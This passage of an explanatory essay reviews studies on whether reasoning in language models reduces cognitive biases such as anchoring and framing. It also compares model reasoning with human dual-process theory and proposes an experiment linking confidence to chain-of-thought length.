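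Kraishan therefore tested whether bias fell as the models wrote more tokens. For most of this analysis, he measured how far the answers moved, regardless of direction. None of the four models became reliably less biased as it thought more. Claude provides the clearest test because its thinking ranged from nothing to several hundred tokens. Its estimated bias rose by 0.003 with each doubling of tokens, or about 0.03 over the whole range, which could easily be chance.

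The reasoning models weren't less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts either. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with thinking off. The reasoning versions scored slightly higher in all four families, by an average of 0.03, but the uncertainty range runs from 0.01 lower to 0.07 higher.

The separate biases gave a stranger result.

| Bias | What it does to people | Models' average score | Reliable across scenarios? |
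|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An arbitrary number pulls estimates towards it | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing | Describing outcomes as gains or losses changes choices | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.59 | No |
| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment makes people carry on | −0.07 | No |
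| Availability | Easily recalled examples seem more common | −0.04 | No |

Only anchoring affected the models as it affects people. Framing shifted their answers in the opposite direction, and three other biases also leaned that way in all seven models. Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained models so hard to avoid familiar human errors that they now overcorrect, but he presents this as a guess, and the data don't test it.

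The loss-aversion score raises a problem for the overall result. Kraishan counts any change in a model's response between two versions of a scenario as bias, because both versions are supposed to contain the same relevant information. But he also says that someone maximising expected value would change their responses as the models did on the loss-aversion questions. If that is right, part of the score measures sensible choices. Loss aversion has by far the largest scores and makes up about a third of the average, so thinking could have reduced real biases while this part stayed the same or grew.

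The finding on anchoring avoids that problem, since nobody should follow an arbitrary number. Anchoring didn't fall reliably with more thinking, though only five scenarios tested it and a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that paying people for accurate estimates didn't reduce anchoring either, so anchoring that persists despite extra effort doesn't clearly differ from the human bias.

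Asking a model to repeat every number in the question before answering lowered the anchoring score in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth of the effect. With five scenarios, the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, found a more mixed effect of reasoning in a much larger experiment. They had 3,600 AI agents each buy one product from each of six categories in a simulated online grocery, with reasoning either off or high. Some agents saw a product already selected, and others saw a cue about what other people choose. More reasoning reduced the influence of the preselected product, mainly in the larger models, and increased the influence of the social cue, mainly in the smaller ones.

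The researchers say the preselected product influences automatic thinking and the social cue influences reflection, so they consider both changes consistent with dual-process theory. Following the social cue may also be harder to call a bias, because an agent reasoning about what to buy for a stranger could sensibly treat other people's choices as a sign of quality.

Neither study tests the longest reasoning chains. Kraishan's conclusions extend only to about 3,400 tokens, and Halimeh and colleagues compared only two settings. But together they make it unsafe to assume that a model with thinking on has corrected the biases of its direct answers, since that depends on the bias and the model.

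### Where the comparison breaks down

In people, deliberation needs working memory and intuition doesn't, so memorising a grid interferes more with deliberation. A model has no such division, because it uses the same weights for a direct answer and for every token of a long chain of thought. Turning thinking on gives it more forward passes and somewhere to write down results. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to a person using a notepad, which is a closer analogy than two systems.

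Some researchers think people may not have two systems either. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* proposes that people decide what to do by completing patterns, much as a language model does. Rules they can state influence them through the current context, while unstated rules have become part of long-term memory. The paper claims that this single process explains the evidence for dual-process theory. If so, having one network would make models more like people. But the theory assumes that human minds resemble language models, so it can't be evidence that they do.

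Deliberation also starts for different reasons in people and reasoning models. In De Neys's account, a person begins to deliberate because two answers seem about equally good. A reasoning model may write a long chain of thought because a developer chose a high effort setting, because the question resembles ones that needed long chains in training, or because the model is uncertain. Goodfire's probes show that a model's activations contain some information about how likely its answer is to be right, but they don't show that this information determines how long the model thinks.

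The most important difference for fast, confident answers is that people can notice how quickly an answer came to mind, which makes it feel more or less right. A standard model gets no such cue when it answers directly, because every forward pass uses the same layers. The nearest equivalent to an answer coming easily may be how strongly the network favours one token over the others, but that reflects how the competing answers compare rather than how long the answer took.

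Chain length is different because the model can read its own text, so it could learn to state less confidence after a long chain. Models tend to be more confident after short chains, but they are also right more often then. Training can remove any link between brevity and overconfidence, as it did when Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate confidence.

### What the comparison is still good for

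Despite these differences, the human research has helped experimenters decide what to test. Without it, they would have had little reason to expect a chain of thought to worsen performance on a task about strings of letters. Even the failed prediction about biases led Kraishan to measure how much reasoning models actually do. He concludes that the comparison "earns its keep as a hypothesis generator", which seems right as long as results can count against the comparison.

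That condition isn't always met. If more thinking reduces a bias, researchers can say that System 2 corrected System 1, and if it increases a bias, they can say that the bias works through System 2. One commentary on De Neys's article compares dual-process theory to Barbapapa, a cartoon character who can take any shape. The theory is even more flexible when applied to models, because researchers can also choose whether "System 2" means a setting, a long chain of thought or a cautious tone.

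Adapting the experiment by Thompson and colleagues to models would give a stricter test. A researcher could ask a reasoning model for a direct answer and a confidence level, then ask the same question in a fresh context without limiting how long the model reasons. When people are less confident in their first answer, they tend to think longer and change it more often. If models behave similarly, low confidence in the direct answer should predict a longer chain of thought, even among questions of the same kind that the model gets right equally often.

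The researcher could then show the model a first answer with a false confidence level attached, as if the model had given it. If the reasoning chain grew longer when the stated confidence was low, the model would be responding to the written confidence level. If the chain's length still followed the model's original uncertainty, something inside the network would be at least partly controlling how long the model reasons, as a feeling of rightness does in people. If the length followed neither, it would be a poor measure of how sure the model had been at the start.
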